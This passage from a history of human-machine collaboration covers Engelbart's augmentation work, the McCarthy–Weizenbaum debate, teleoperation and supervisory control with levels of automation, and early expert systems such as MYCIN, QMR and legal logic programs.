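Writing with a brick tied to the pencil was slower and less precise. Writing faster meant writing larger, and copying out the passage twice tired an untrained arm. Engelbart then asked how a civilisation with no better pencil would have developed. He thought its institutions would have been very different, because keeping government records, doing commercial accounts and writing out long, careful arguments would have been exhausting. In the title of his figure, he described the brick as a way to "De-Augment" the individual.

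Engelbart's brick demonstration shows that a bad tool makes writing harder. It does not show that people think worse as a result, since nobody tested the writers' reasoning, and some of them might have relied more on memory. It also does not show that a tool better than a pencil would help as much as the brick hurt. Engelbart called his view a hypothesis, and the demonstration illustrates it more than it tests it.

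### The 1968 demonstration

In December 1968 Engelbart showed a conference in San Francisco what his group had built. Notes accompanying *Douglas Carl Engelbart developing the underlying concepts for contemporary computing* describe it as a 90-minute live public demonstration. Using a screen, keyboard and mouse, he rearranged a shopping list, followed links between pieces of text, and worked on a shared display with colleagues at SRI, some 30 miles away.

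The demonstration showed an audience used to punched cards that a person could work with a computer moment by moment on ordinary text. It also showed several parts of Engelbart's framework working together, including new ways of organising documents and people trained to use them. But the demonstrators had built the system themselves, and nobody compared them with an equally practised team using paper, so the demonstration could not show how much the system improved their problem-solving.

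With his left hand, Engelbart worked a keyset, a small device with five keys that the user pressed in combinations, like chords on a piano. The mouse spread everywhere, but the keyset never became nearly as popular. A beginner can use a mouse within minutes, while the keyset takes practice. Buyers adopted the artifact without most of the training, roughly as Engelbart had expected of markets.

### Machines that think alone

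John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had a different ambition. In 1955 they and two colleagues proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on "artificial intelligence", a phrase that historians generally credit to McCarthy. McCarthy (2007) later defined the field in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines".

McCarthy and Minsky would have counted it a success if a program found a correct geometry proof by itself, even if the proof baffled a student. Engelbart would have counted that a failure, because he would have wanted the student to find and understand the proof with the computer's help.

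The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) of the US Department of Defense funded both camps, so it would be too simple to describe them as hostile. In 1962 Licklider became the first director of ARPA's information-processing office. Stockman notes in *Generative AI and the Ethical Risks Associated with Human-Computer Symbiosis* that this office funded Minsky's AI laboratory, that ARPA also funded Engelbart, and that Minsky named Licklider as one of his mentors.

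Overlapping ideas are better evidence of agreement than shared funding, since an agency can back two rivals to see which wins. In his 1960 paper, Licklider counted himself among AI's supporters by referring to "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence". McCarthy was an early advocate of time-sharing, which symbiosis needed. Engelbart wrote that people had been developing "artificial intelligence" for centuries, by which he meant writing and other aids to thought. In a 1970s review of Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, the geneticist Lederberg described AI as an effort to "emulate and bolster" human reasoning, which covers both programmes.

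Licklider and the AI researchers disagreed largely about timing. All of them expected machines to think well by themselves eventually, and Licklider wanted to make good use of the years before that happened. Their aims also differed, and Stockman still considers Minsky's philosophy entirely different from Licklider's.

### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum thought the timing didn't matter. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. It understood nothing, but people confided in it, and some psychiatrists hoped that computers might one day treat patients. Weizenbaum was appalled. His 1976 book was about applying computers to "tasks that ought to be done only by humans", as Buchanan (1976) put it in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*.

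Judging was one of those tasks. In the book, Weizenbaum recalls that McCarthy asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered that there is nothing. Weizenbaum found the question itself obscene.

McCarthy's draft review wrongly attributed to Weizenbaum the view that computers would remain stupid. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) quoted his own statement that he saw no way to put a bound on a computer's intelligence. He argued that people learn what matters by growing up as human beings. In his view, a computer learns from a different kind of experience, so its intelligence will always be alien to some human affairs, however great it becomes. A judge deciding which parent a child should live with has been a child, and may remember what it was like to lose someone. On Weizenbaum's account, a machine with every relevant fact would still lack something needed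 for the decision.

Weizenbaum objected to computer psychotherapy even if it removed the patient's symptoms. He compared it to lobotomy, which "cured" some mental disorders but did terrible harm. Surgeons need some detachment to cut into a living person, but he feared that many end up seeing patients, and eventually themselves, as objects. A patient treated by a machine might learn to see themselves that way too. He presented this as a belief and a fear, and gave no evidence that it had happened.

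### McCarthy's reply

Two days later, McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, offered a counterexample to the argument about experience. People who are both deaf and blind miss a great deal of ordinary experience, he wrote, yet come to understand the world much as others do. The example shows that a person can do without some kinds of experience, but it is less persuasive about computers, because a deaf and blind person still has a body, feels pain and depends on other people.

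McCarthy's argument about lobotomy was stronger. He said the operation does not cure people if it destroys essential parts of their personality. The fault then lies with a definition of "cure" that leaves out the harm. He thought it premature to work on a computer psychotherapist and knew of no such project he would support. But he asked why the attempt should be immoral if researchers tested the program for effectiveness and side effects, as they would a medicine.

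That is a reasonable answer to harms that an experiment can measure. Researchers could, for example, ask patients whether they had come to think of themselves as objects. It is a weaker answer to a defendant who objects to being sentenced by a machine at all, because an experiment could show that the sentences were consistent without answering that objection.

McCarthy also demanded a definition of "obscenity", and asked how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of not being guilty of it. He feared that vague moral language would give outsiders the power to approve or block research. Weizenbaum's book does offer a rule of sorts, condemning projects that use a computer to replace a human function involving respect, understanding and love. The rule seems to cover a custody case and exclude a parking fine, but most decisions by courts and public offices lie somewhere between the two.

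McCarthy proposed an oral debate at MIT and conceded some smaller points, including that science is not the main source of everything people know, but he did not concede the main ones. In September, Weizenbaum (1976) wrote that McCarthy seemed unwilling to modify his review, or, in the word Weizenbaum preferred, to "correct" it. Ten years later, in *Reply to Weizenbaum*, McCarthy (1986) was still referring people to the review, with copies available on request.

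## Controlling robots at a distance, from the 1940s to 2000

### Goertz's arms

In the 1940s, people who worked with highly radioactive material needed to pick up, pour and cut it without going near it. At Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, the engineer Raymond Goertz built them a pair of mechanical arms. The operator stood outside a shielded room, called a hot cell, and moved one arm by hand. Metal tapes and cables made the second arm, inside the cell, copy the movement. Engineers called the arm outside the cell the master and the arm inside it the slave. *Teleoperation* is a person's direct control of a machine from a distance.

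The cables also carried force back to the operator, who felt a bump when the remote hand hit a flask. When electric motors replaced the cables, engineers had to measure the force at one end and recreate it at the other. Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* describes several ways to do this, one of which compares the positions of the remote arm and the control arm that the operator moves. If the control arm has moved ten centimetres and the remote arm has stopped after eight, something is probably in the way, and the gap indicates how hard the remote arm is pushing against it. Motors in the control arm then push back on the operator's hand. The arms' own weight and friction always blur what the operator feels.

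Once wires replaced cables and television replaced the window, the operator could be much further away. The US Navy put remote arms on submarines, and offshore oil firms used similar arms to replace divers, especially as the work moved into deeper water. The operator still directed every movement, so the arms extended the body as Licklider's crane did.

### Move and wait

Suppose an operator on Earth is lowering a gripper onto a rock on the Moon. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, put the round trip for a signal by relay satellite at five to six seconds. The operator moves her hand ten centimetres and the picture does not change, so she moves it further. Five seconds later, she sees the gripper hit the rock. She pulls back, sees nothing happen, pulls back more and ends up far too high. Each correction is based on a picture that is seconds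 old, so it may be wrong by the time it reaches the gripper.

Delayed force feedback is worse than a delayed picture. The operator's hand feels a push from a collision that happened seconds ago, and the push moves the control, which sends the remote arm a command she never intended. Sheridan reports that both theory and experiment had ruled out feeding delayed force continuously to the hand steering the arm.

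At MIT, Thomas Sheridan and his doctoral student William Ferrell measured how people handle a transmission delay when controlling a remote manipulator. They began with a simple task in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (Sheridan and Ferrell, 1963). *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965) reported on both simple and complex tasks, using a manipulator that could only grasp and move in two directions. Without being told to, most operators made a move, waited to see its result, and then made the next one.

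Because people did this so consistently, Ferrell could predict how long a task would take under delay from data collected without any. In simplified form,

time with delay ≈ time without delay + number of waits × length of delay.

If stacking a block normally takes 8 seconds and involves six waits, a 3.5-second delay raises the time to 8 + 6 × 3.5 = 29 seconds.

Black, another of Sheridan's students, tested whether this held for a more capable arm that could move and turn in every direction. He created the delay by running one videotape through two recorders. The first recorded the picture and the second, 26.25 inches further along the tape, played it back 3.5 seconds later. Three students stacked blocks, moved pegs between holes and fitted plates over pegs, 360 times in all, half with the delay. All three moved and waited, and the total time again rose in line with the number of waits. The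 delay hurt most in the final positioning, where a small error matters and people make many short moves.

The experiment also revealed a problem the formula does not account for. The students had to hold the control still for 3.5 seconds at a time, and their breathing alone could move it enough to spoil a precise alignment.

Decades later, participants in a remote surgery study, *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, also began to move and pause, and the researchers had to impose a time limit and a set pace to prevent it. The strategy depends on the object staying still between moves, so it doesn't work with a moving target. In *Effects of Time Delay in the Visual Feedback Loop*, Leslie gave 36 people a tracking task with delays of up to ten seconds. Their tracking got worse as the delay grew, though not linearly.

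### One instruction instead of twenty

Mars makes the cost of waiting much clearer. Suppose that the round trip takes 20 minutes and that placing a drill on a rock takes twenty small corrections. An operator who moves and waits will spend

20 × 20 = 400 minutes

waiting, which is six hours and forty minutes. If the drill has its own sensors and a computer that can make the corrections, the operator can send one instruction, "put the drill on this rock", and hear back after one round trip. The twenty corrections might add half a second each. The first attempt could easily fail, but the machine would have to fail nineteen times before this method took as long as steering by hand.

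In *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) addressed this problem for work "on the moon and beyond". In the terms Wiener used for gunnery, they moved the fast feedback loop to the far end, where the remote computer corrects the drill's position by itself. The person sends goals and looks at results in a second, slower loop. They called this *supervisory control*, by analogy with a manager and a subordinate.

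It is also useful when there is almost no delay. A gripped object can slip before a person can react, but a computer next to the gripper can tighten the grip in time. Hill and Bliss, at the Stanford Research Institute, compared increasingly automatic kinds of control and found that programmed motions helped both with a three-second delay and without one.

Sheridan also describes a way to handle delay without supervisory control, using a display that draws a stick-figure arm over the delayed television picture. The figure moves as soon as the operator does and shows where the real arm should end up, so she can make several moves before stopping to check. She stays in direct control, but she is relying on a prediction that will not show a rock the computer doesn't know about.

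### The supervisor's six jobs

In *Automation*, Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning. SUPERMAN, short for "supervisory manipulation", illustrates these tasks. Sheridan's student Thurston Brooks built the system at MIT in the late 1970s, and one of its example jobs was to take a nut off a bolt and put it in a box.

The operator first *plans* the job. The hand will grip the nut, rotate it half a turn, pull gently to test whether it is free, and repeat if it is not.

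Then she programs it, mostly by demonstration. She guides the remote arm to the nut and presses a button to record the position, then turns the hand and records that, and sets the force of the grip. She also enters a test. If the arm meets more than a set resistance when it pulls, the nut is still on the bolt and the computer goes back to turning it. This test lets the machine finish the job without her help, however long the bolt is. She can save the whole sequence under one button and use it on the next nut, even if it is at a different angle.

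While the arm works, she *monitors* it. If the nut has turned thirty times and still hasn't come off, she has to *diagnose* the trouble, which might be a stripped thread or a resistance setting so low that friction alone exceeds it. To *intervene*, she can press a stop button or pull on the control arm. By then the control arm and the remote arm are probably in different positions, so the system has to align them before she can steer. Afterwards she *learns* from what happened and changes the setting.

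The six jobs require different abilities, and a person can be good at writing the program and bad at watching it run, as later accidents and experiments showed. They also shift much of the control to before the robot acts. An operator of Goertz's arms could change her mind halfway through a movement. If the drill on Mars slips, its supervisor sees this ten minutes later and her command to stop takes another ten minutes to arrive, so she controls the drill mostly through what she planned and programmed beforehand.

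Brooks and Sheridan compared SUPERMAN with several kinds of manual control. *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* reports that SUPERMAN did better in most cases. Their paper *Superman* reports that the system helped even without a delay, except when the alternative was a master arm with force feedback, a version of Goertz's invention.

By 1984, power stations and aircraft also had supervisors of this kind. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop of nine experts, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) admitted that engineers were "neophytes" at designing such systems. Government and industry were adopting them anyway because the computers were available.

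### Ten levels

Undersea work raised the question of how much to hand over. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers could share the control of underwater vehicles and their arms. Nobody could yet build a machine that would do this work alone, so they set out a range of partial solutions. Their table ran to three pages, with one column for the person's actions, another for the computer's, and arrows between them. Most engineers know it from a much shorter version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000:

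| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
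| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

Suppose a robot submersible has found a lost instrument on the seabed and has to grip it somewhere. At level 3, the computer outlines three places the arm can reach, and the operator picks one. At level 6, it highlights the handle and grips it after ten seconds unless she presses stop. At level 8, it grips the handle, and she finds out which part it chose only if she asks.

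If the handle is badly rusted, the operator at level 3 will probably notice while she compares the three places. At level 6 she will notice if she is looking at the screen during those ten seconds. At level 8 she may not find out until the handle comes up without the instrument.

Levels 2 to 5 put the person in the loop, and level 6 puts her on the loop. Her ability to intervene at level 6 depends on how much time she has. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reproduces the 1978 description, in which the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". By 2000 this had become "a restricted time to veto". Ten seconds may be plenty for a rusty handle and far too short for a decision that requires reading a file. Johnson and colleagues also point out that the 1978 table does not list "stop" among the person's actions at this level, although the description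 depends on it.

### Four stages

The ten levels describe one decision, but most machines do several kinds of work. In their 2000 paper, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided this work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A designer can give each stage its own level of automation.

On the submersible, the sonar might sweep the seabed automatically and the computer might pick out anything shaped like the instrument. The operator could still choose where to grip, and the arm could then close by itself. Calling this machine "level 3" would describe the decision accurately but would be misleading about the other steps, which are automatic. In SAGE, too, people decided whether to attack while computers did much of the rest.

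Separate levels also let a designer automate the dull parts while keeping the operator involved. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes the hope behind intermediate levels of automation in general, that people who stay involved will understand the situation better and be more prepared to take over.

The stages still depend on one another, and scoring them separately can hide this. If the computer has mistaken a rock for the instrument, being free to choose a grip does not help the operator. She also cannot choose a sound lifting strap if the computer has left it off its shortlist. Johnson and colleagues ask who really holds the power when one party filters the options and the other cannot find out what they were. On the scale of ten, however, offering a filtered list counts as modest help.

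### A quantity to divide

Both the ten levels and the four stages make it easy to assume the trade-off that Shneiderman rejects, in which the person loses whatever control the machine gains. Sheridan and Verplank instead thought that as computers improved, "the need for improved man-computer interaction will increase, not diminish". The title of their table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", and Johnson and colleagues quote Sheridan's later remark that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

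Johnson and colleagues argue that a single scale mixes up two meanings of autonomy. A machine can be *self-sufficient*, meaning able to do the job without help, or *self-directed*, meaning free from outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner can clean a room without help. Engineers can tightly control even a very capable Mars rover. A submersible that can find, choose and grip an object, but starts only when somebody tells it to, is high in self-sufficiency and low in self-direction. Rating it "level 6" averages the two and gives the designer little guidance on what to build.

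They recommend that the designer list what each side needs from the other. The operator needs the options, the computer's reasons, how confident it is and whether it is running late. The computer needs her preferences, her limits on what it may do and, for some actions, her approval. More automation can make this list longer. The operator of Goertz's arms needed no explanation of why they had gripped something, because she controlled the grip herself.

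Tong describes Shneiderman's scheme as a chart with one axis for automation and another for human control. Goertz's arms would be high on control and low on automation. An airbag is the reverse, since it fires long before a driver could approve it. Shneiderman wants designers to aim for the corner where both are high, where he would put the digital camera.

The camera is a fair test because it is clear what each side controls. On a common setting, the photographer chooses how wide the lens opens and the camera calculates how long to keep the shutter open. To blur a waterfall, she can turn a dial and set the time herself, and the camera will calculate the opening instead. The old trade-off holds for the shutter time alone, because either she sets it or the camera does. But she wanted a photograph of a waterfall, and the camera's quick arithmetic makes her more likely to get the one she had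 in mind. Shneiderman's claim is therefore right about the photograph but wrong about the shutter time. The 1978 table dealt only with single steps, so the two schemes conflict less than they seem to.

The camera also makes control easy in ways that many machines do not. The photographer sees the result at once, can tell whether she likes it, and can easily try again. If the camera focuses on the wrong face, she moves the focus and presses the button again. The Mars drill is just as automated, and its supervisor can choose the rock, cap the force and forbid drilling near a crack. She can get far more done in a day than somebody who moves and waits, but she can't repair the rock if the drill splits it.

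## Expert systems as advisers to doctors and lawyers, 1970–1999

In the 1970s, researchers built programs that gave professionals advice, unlike remote arms, which did physical work on an operator's orders. They called these programs *expert systems* because each contained specialists' knowledge. The doctor or lawyer decided whether to act on the advice, but often had little control over how the program reached it.

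### MYCIN's rules

Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues developed MYCIN at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. A laboratory can take days to grow and identify the bacteria in a sample, and a patient with meningitis may die in that time. The doctor therefore has to treat the likely causes before knowing which one is present.

MYCIN had several hundred rules of the form "if these things are true, there is some evidence for this conclusion". It used them by *backward chaining*, which means starting from the goal and working back to the facts. The goal was to choose drugs, which depended on which organisms might be causing the infection, so MYCIN looked up every rule with a conclusion about organisms. Those rules had conditions, so it looked for other rules that could settle them, and so on. When it needed a fact that no rule could settle,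 such as the patient's age, it prompted the doctor for it.

### One rule in a consultation

*Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a session about a real Stanford patient, a 34-year-old man with meningitis, although MYCIN played no part in his treatment. Question 35 is whether he caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the user types WHY, and MYCIN prints the rule it is trying to apply, RULE545. In plainer words, the rule is:

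If
- the patient has meningitis, and
- the stained sample of spinal fluid shows no organisms, and
- the infection is bacterial, and
- the patient has had no neurosurgery, and
- the patient is more than ten days old, and
- the patient caught the infection in hospital,

then there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.75), *Klebsiella* (0.5) and some other bacteria.

MYCIN has already established the first five conditions, so the rule now depends on the user's answer. Before answering, the user checks two of those conditions. The user enters HOW 2.3 to see how MYCIN established that the infection is bacterial, and MYCIN lists seven relevant rules. The user enters HOW 2.5 to check the patient's age, and MYCIN refers back to the answer to question 2. The user then answers yes, and the rule takes effect.

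If a user types WHY when MYCIN prompts for whether the patient has burns, the program displays a rule linking burns to a particular bacterium. Typing WHY again moves the explanation one step closer to the program's goal, showing that MYCIN identifies bacteria in order to choose drugs. After 43 questions, MYCIN recommends ampicillin and gentamicin, with doses for a 70-kilogram man. When the user requests an alternative without ampicillin, it recommends gentamicin with penicillin.

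With these commands, a doctor who thought MYCIN's reasoning was poor could see exactly where it went wrong. RULE280, for example, uses the patient's race as evidence about a fungal infection, and MYCIN could print the rule's author, its medical justification and a journal reference. Current duties to explain automated decisions would be much easier to meet if every system had a list of rules like MYCIN's. But WHY and HOW only showed which rules MYCIN had used, not whether those rules were true or whether the list was missing any it needed.

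### What 0.74 means

The numbers in the rules are *certainty factors*, which run from −1 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. If a rule's conditions were themselves uncertain, MYCIN multiplied the rule's number by the certainty of its weakest condition. For the Stanford patient, the evidence that the infection was bacterial had reached 0.98. If the other conditions were certain, RULE545 supported *E. coli* with a strength of

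0.75 × 0.98 ≈ 0.74.

RULE557, which took account of the patient's white blood cell count, also supported *E. coli*. MYCIN combined two pieces of favourable evidence, *x* and *y*, by the formula

*x* + *y*(1 − *x*).

The second piece closes part of the gap left by the first. If RULE557 also contributed 0.74, the total would be 0.74 + 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.93, which matches the figure in the typescript.

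The figure of 0.93 combines rule strengths that specialists chose by judgement, so it does not mean that 93 out of 100 such patients have *E. coli*. The formula also treats the two rules as separate evidence, but they may overlap, since a patient with a very low white cell count may well have been in hospital already. Szolovits and Pauker, in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, call the scheme "idiosyncratic" and recall that its designers had to revise it. In the 1980s, other researchers turned to networks that record which facts depend on which, so that a program can handle the probabilities consistently.

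MYCIN could work with rough numbers because leaving a serious infection untreated is usually much more dangerous than giving an unnecessary antibiotic. It therefore recommended drugs for every organism it rated as a likely cause, of which there were four in this case.

### MYCIN against the specialists

*The Problem of Evaluation* describes the first two tests of MYCIN. In the first, five Stanford specialists approved just under 75% of the program's advice on 15 cases. In the second, ten specialists, half of them from other institutions, again approved about 75%. The judges knew they were assessing a computer, and there were signs that this made them stricter. The developers also did not know what score a human specialist would have received.

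*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) dealt with both problems. A doctor unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases. MYCIN, seven Stanford doctors and a medical student prescribed treatment from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that a computer was involved.

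| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (out of 80) | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 65% |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 | 42.5% to 62.5% |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 | 60% |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 57.5% |
| Resident | 36 | 45% |
| Medical student | 24 | 30% |

MYCIN ranked first, but it beat the best faculty specialist by only two ratings out of 80, which is too small a margin across ten cases to show that it was better. The result is reasonable evidence that MYCIN could prescribe about as well as specialists when both worked from the same summary.

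The low scores mostly reflect how much experts disagree about hard cases. In one case, a majority of the judges approved MYCIN's drugs for tuberculosis and two rejected them. MYCIN did better on another measure, since its drugs always covered the treatable organism that turned out to be responsible. So did those chosen by three of the five faculty specialists and by the doctors who had treated the patients. Those doctors did this partly by prescribing more drugs. They gave two or three in eight of the cases, and in six of those one or none would have been enough.

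The study tested doctors against MYCIN, much as Meehl had compared experts with formulas. Nobody gave a doctor MYCIN's advice and measured whether the doctor then prescribed better, so the 65% figure is not evidence of complementarity. MYCIN also depended, as Meehl's formulas did, on a person first noticing signs such as a rash or a stiff neck.

### Why MYCIN never reached the ward

Yu and colleagues listed legal implications among the unanswered questions. But in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, the developers gave more practical reasons why doctors never used MYCIN in routine care. Two of their infectious disease experts were leaving Stanford, money was hard to find, and the computer scientists wanted to work on something new. They could still have tested MYCIN in a clinic with little extra effort, but decided not to because they expected doctors to reject it.

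A doctor who wanted MYCIN's advice would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to dozens of questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. When MYCIN's computer was busy, the consultation could take half an hour to an hour. Most doctors were also already quite satisfied with how they chose antibiotics.

Backward chaining added to the trouble, because a doctor who had noticed something crucial could not mention it until MYCIN asked about it. The developers had chosen backward chaining largely because it let MYCIN ask questions with answers of one or two words, so they did not have to write a program that understood English. Alain Bonnet, a visiting researcher from France, built an addition called BAOBAB that accepted a description of the patient at the start, but it never worked well enough for the team to include it.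 Doctors who put a case to a language model today can start wherever they like.

The developers stopped active research on MYCIN in late 1978. Within five years, new antibiotics had changed the treatment of several common infections, and MYCIN's rules were badly out of date.

In a survey that the Stanford team began in 1980, doctors rated an advice program's ability to explain its reasoning as the most important requirement. MYCIN had that ability, but its developers still did not expect anyone to use it. Their next program, ONCOCIN, helped doctors manage chemotherapy, and the team designed it around a paper form doctors already filled in. Doctors could enter most facts in any order, leave blanks and change the recommended treatment, all in five to seven minutes. The Stanford cancer clinic began using ONCOCIN on a limited scale in May 1981.

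### The Greek Oracle

At the University of Pittsburgh, the physician Jack Myers and the computer scientist Harry Pople tried to build a program, INTERNIST-1, that covered all of internal medicine. Randolph Miller, who joined them as a medical student, describes the project in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR)* (2010). The program had a list of findings for each disease. Each finding had two numbers, one for how strongly it points to the disease and one for how often patients with the disease have it. For alcoholic hepatitis, fever has a 0 for the first, because so many illnesses cause fever, and a 4 out of 5 for the second. Reviewing the literature for a single disease usually took one person two to four weeks of full-time work.

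The program was also slow to use. A doctor had to translate the patient's record into a vocabulary of 5,000 findings, type in the relevant ones and wait, which typically took 60 to 90 minutes.

Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, blamed the ambitions of the early developers, including their own. In the Greek Oracle model, the doctor gives the machine the facts and waits for a diagnosis. This makes sense only if the doctor has nothing more to contribute. Miller and his colleagues came to realise that few doctors lose all their diagnostic ability when a case becomes difficult. Doctors know the patient and may want help with only one part of the problem.

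Quick Medical Reference, or QMR, kept INTERNIST-1's disease lists but let the doctor direct the diagnosis. A doctor could look up the most common findings of a disease, or enter a few findings and ask which diseases fitted them. For example, fever, a certain heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red cell measurement produced 135 possibilities, with an infection of the heart's lining at the top. The doctor could also propose a diagnosis, and QMR would list the findings it explained, those it predicted but the patient lacked, and those worth looking for next. These requests took from a few seconds to a few minutes.

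In 1999 Charles Friedman and colleagues published a study in which students, residents and faculty doctors diagnosed difficult cases before and after consulting QMR or a similar program, ILIAD. Their lists of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 39.5% of cases beforehand and 45.4% afterwards. This is a modest example of augmentation, and some of the improvement may have come from looking at each case a second time.

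QMR is no longer on sale. Miller suspects that sales faltered because buyers had too little training. When his team demonstrated QMR to doctors, even very capable ones could not use it productively after a one-hour lecture. They had to sit down with an experienced user and try it on problems of their own. In *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Miller acknowledged that no single diagnostic system was in widespread use by 1994, but he thought this gave a misleading impression of the field because many simpler programs had spread.

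### Technicians who had to improvise

The psychologist David Woods had made a similar criticism in *Cognitive Technologies*, five years before the "Greek Oracle" article. He described a hypothetical expert system whose user gathers data for the machine and filters out its bad answers. The user is responsible for the result but can only accept or reject its answers. If a mistaken override would have serious enough consequences, the user may accept every answer, and the authority to override then means very little. Woods also asked how a person who mostly enters data would acquire the expertise to recognise a bad answer.

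Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians with different amounts of experience who used an expert system to find faults of varying difficulty in electromechanical equipment. The system specified what to test or observe, the technicians entered the result, and the system chose the next step, so in principle they only needed to follow instructions.

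In practice, following instructions was often not enough. Some instructions left out details that the technician had to supply, such as whether the motor should be running when a voltage was measured. Sometimes the equipment was in a condition that the system's designers had not foreseen, or an earlier mistake had led the system to look for the wrong fault. The system could not recover by itself, so the technician had to work out what had gone wrong. Technicians who formed their own ideas about the fault and guided the system did better than those who passively obeyed it.

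That comparison has a weakness, because better technicians may be more inclined to take charge. Telling a weak technician to be more active might not help much. The observations of what went wrong are more persuasive. The designers had treated the technician as a pair of hands, yet the diagnosis often depended on the technician's understanding of the equipment. Roth and colleagues concluded that designers should build the machine to help a person solve the problem, and should judge the person and machine together.

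### Tax law as a program

Law looked like a promising subject for expert systems because legislators already write much of it as rules. In the 1970s the American legal scholar L. Thorne McCarty wrote TAXMAN, a program about the taxation of company reorganisations. He described it in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1977.

McCarty's TAXMAN represented companies, shares and exchanges as logical facts, and checked whether those facts satisfied definitions in American tax law. Under that law, shareholders who swap their shares in certain reorganisations do not have to pay tax on the exchange at the time. In one kind, a company acquires another company's shares solely in return for its own voting shares, and immediately afterwards must hold at least 80% of the other company's voting power and 80% of any other shares. A deal does not qualify if the buyer ends up with 79% or pays partly in cash.

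Courts sometimes look beyond a statute's definitions. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a taxpayer arranged a reorganisation that fitted the words of the statute, but the Supreme Court refused to treat it as one because it had no business purpose beyond avoiding tax. A program that applied only the statute's wording would accept the deal. McCarty recognised that TAXMAN's fixed definitions could not capture concepts like business purpose. In TAXMAN II, he tried to represent a legal concept through typical examples and the ways lawyers stretch them to cover a new case.

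### A baby born in Leeds

In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and four colleagues published *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*. They had translated a large part of the 1981 Act into Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. Like MYCIN, the program could work backwards from a question, ask the user for missing facts and show how it reached its answer.

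The Act's first provision becomes a rule roughly like this:

A person born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, their father or mother was a British citizen or was settled in the United Kingdom.

If a baby was born in Leeds in 1985 to a Brazilian mother and a British father who were not married, somebody who reads only this provision will probably conclude that the baby is British through the father. But a definition nearly fifty sections later in the original Act excluded unmarried fathers. A correct program always applies that definition, which a tired official might forget.

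The baby's citizenship now depends on whether the mother was "settled", which the Act defines, in part, as being ordinarily resident with no time limit on her stay. An official can check the time limit in her documents. But if she spends half of each year working in Lisbon, it is harder to say whether she is ordinarily resident in Britain. The House of Lords had held in 1982 that the phrase meant living somewhere voluntarily and for a settled purpose. The programmer could add this as another rule, but the program would then need to be told whether her purpose was settled, and at some point a person has to look at her life and decide.

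The provision on abandoned babies needs a person for another reason. The law treats a newborn found abandoned in Britain as having been born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog handles this neatly because it can treat any statement it fails to prove as false. If nobody has entered evidence about the parents, the program concludes that the baby is British, whether the police searched for them for six months or never looked.

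The legal scholar Philip Leith attacked the project in *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming*. He objected to the idea that legislation consists of clear rules that a programmer need only translate into logic. In his view, a rule gets its meaning from the courts and officials who interpret it, so a programmer who writes it as logic has chosen an interpretation without any authority to do so.

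Sergot and his colleagues had presented their program as an experiment in expressing legislation as logic, and accepted that it could not settle the meaning of vague terms by itself. In a 1990 article, Kowalski and Sergot defended programs with one fixed interpretation as useful for the routine administration of complicated law. For hard cases, they proposed programs with several conflicting interpretations, so that a lawyer could see what followed from each.

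This is a good answer for an office that already works from one official interpretation. Writing that interpretation as a program at least makes it consistent and open to inspection. But somebody still has to notice when a case is not routine, and an official who types "yes" beside "ordinarily resident" may not realise there was anything to decide. Leith was also right that the choice of interpretation matters. A programmer's misreading affects every applicant, rather than only those who come to one official's desk.

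### Qian's experts around a model

In 1990 the Chinese rocket scientist Qian Xuesen and two colleagues, Yu Jingyuan and Dai Ruwei, proposed a way to study what they called open complex giant systems, such as a national economy. Nobody had a set of rules for solving problems in these systems. Their method, which became known as *metasynthesis*, was meant to combine the knowledge of many experts with statistical data and computers, and to keep people in the leading role.

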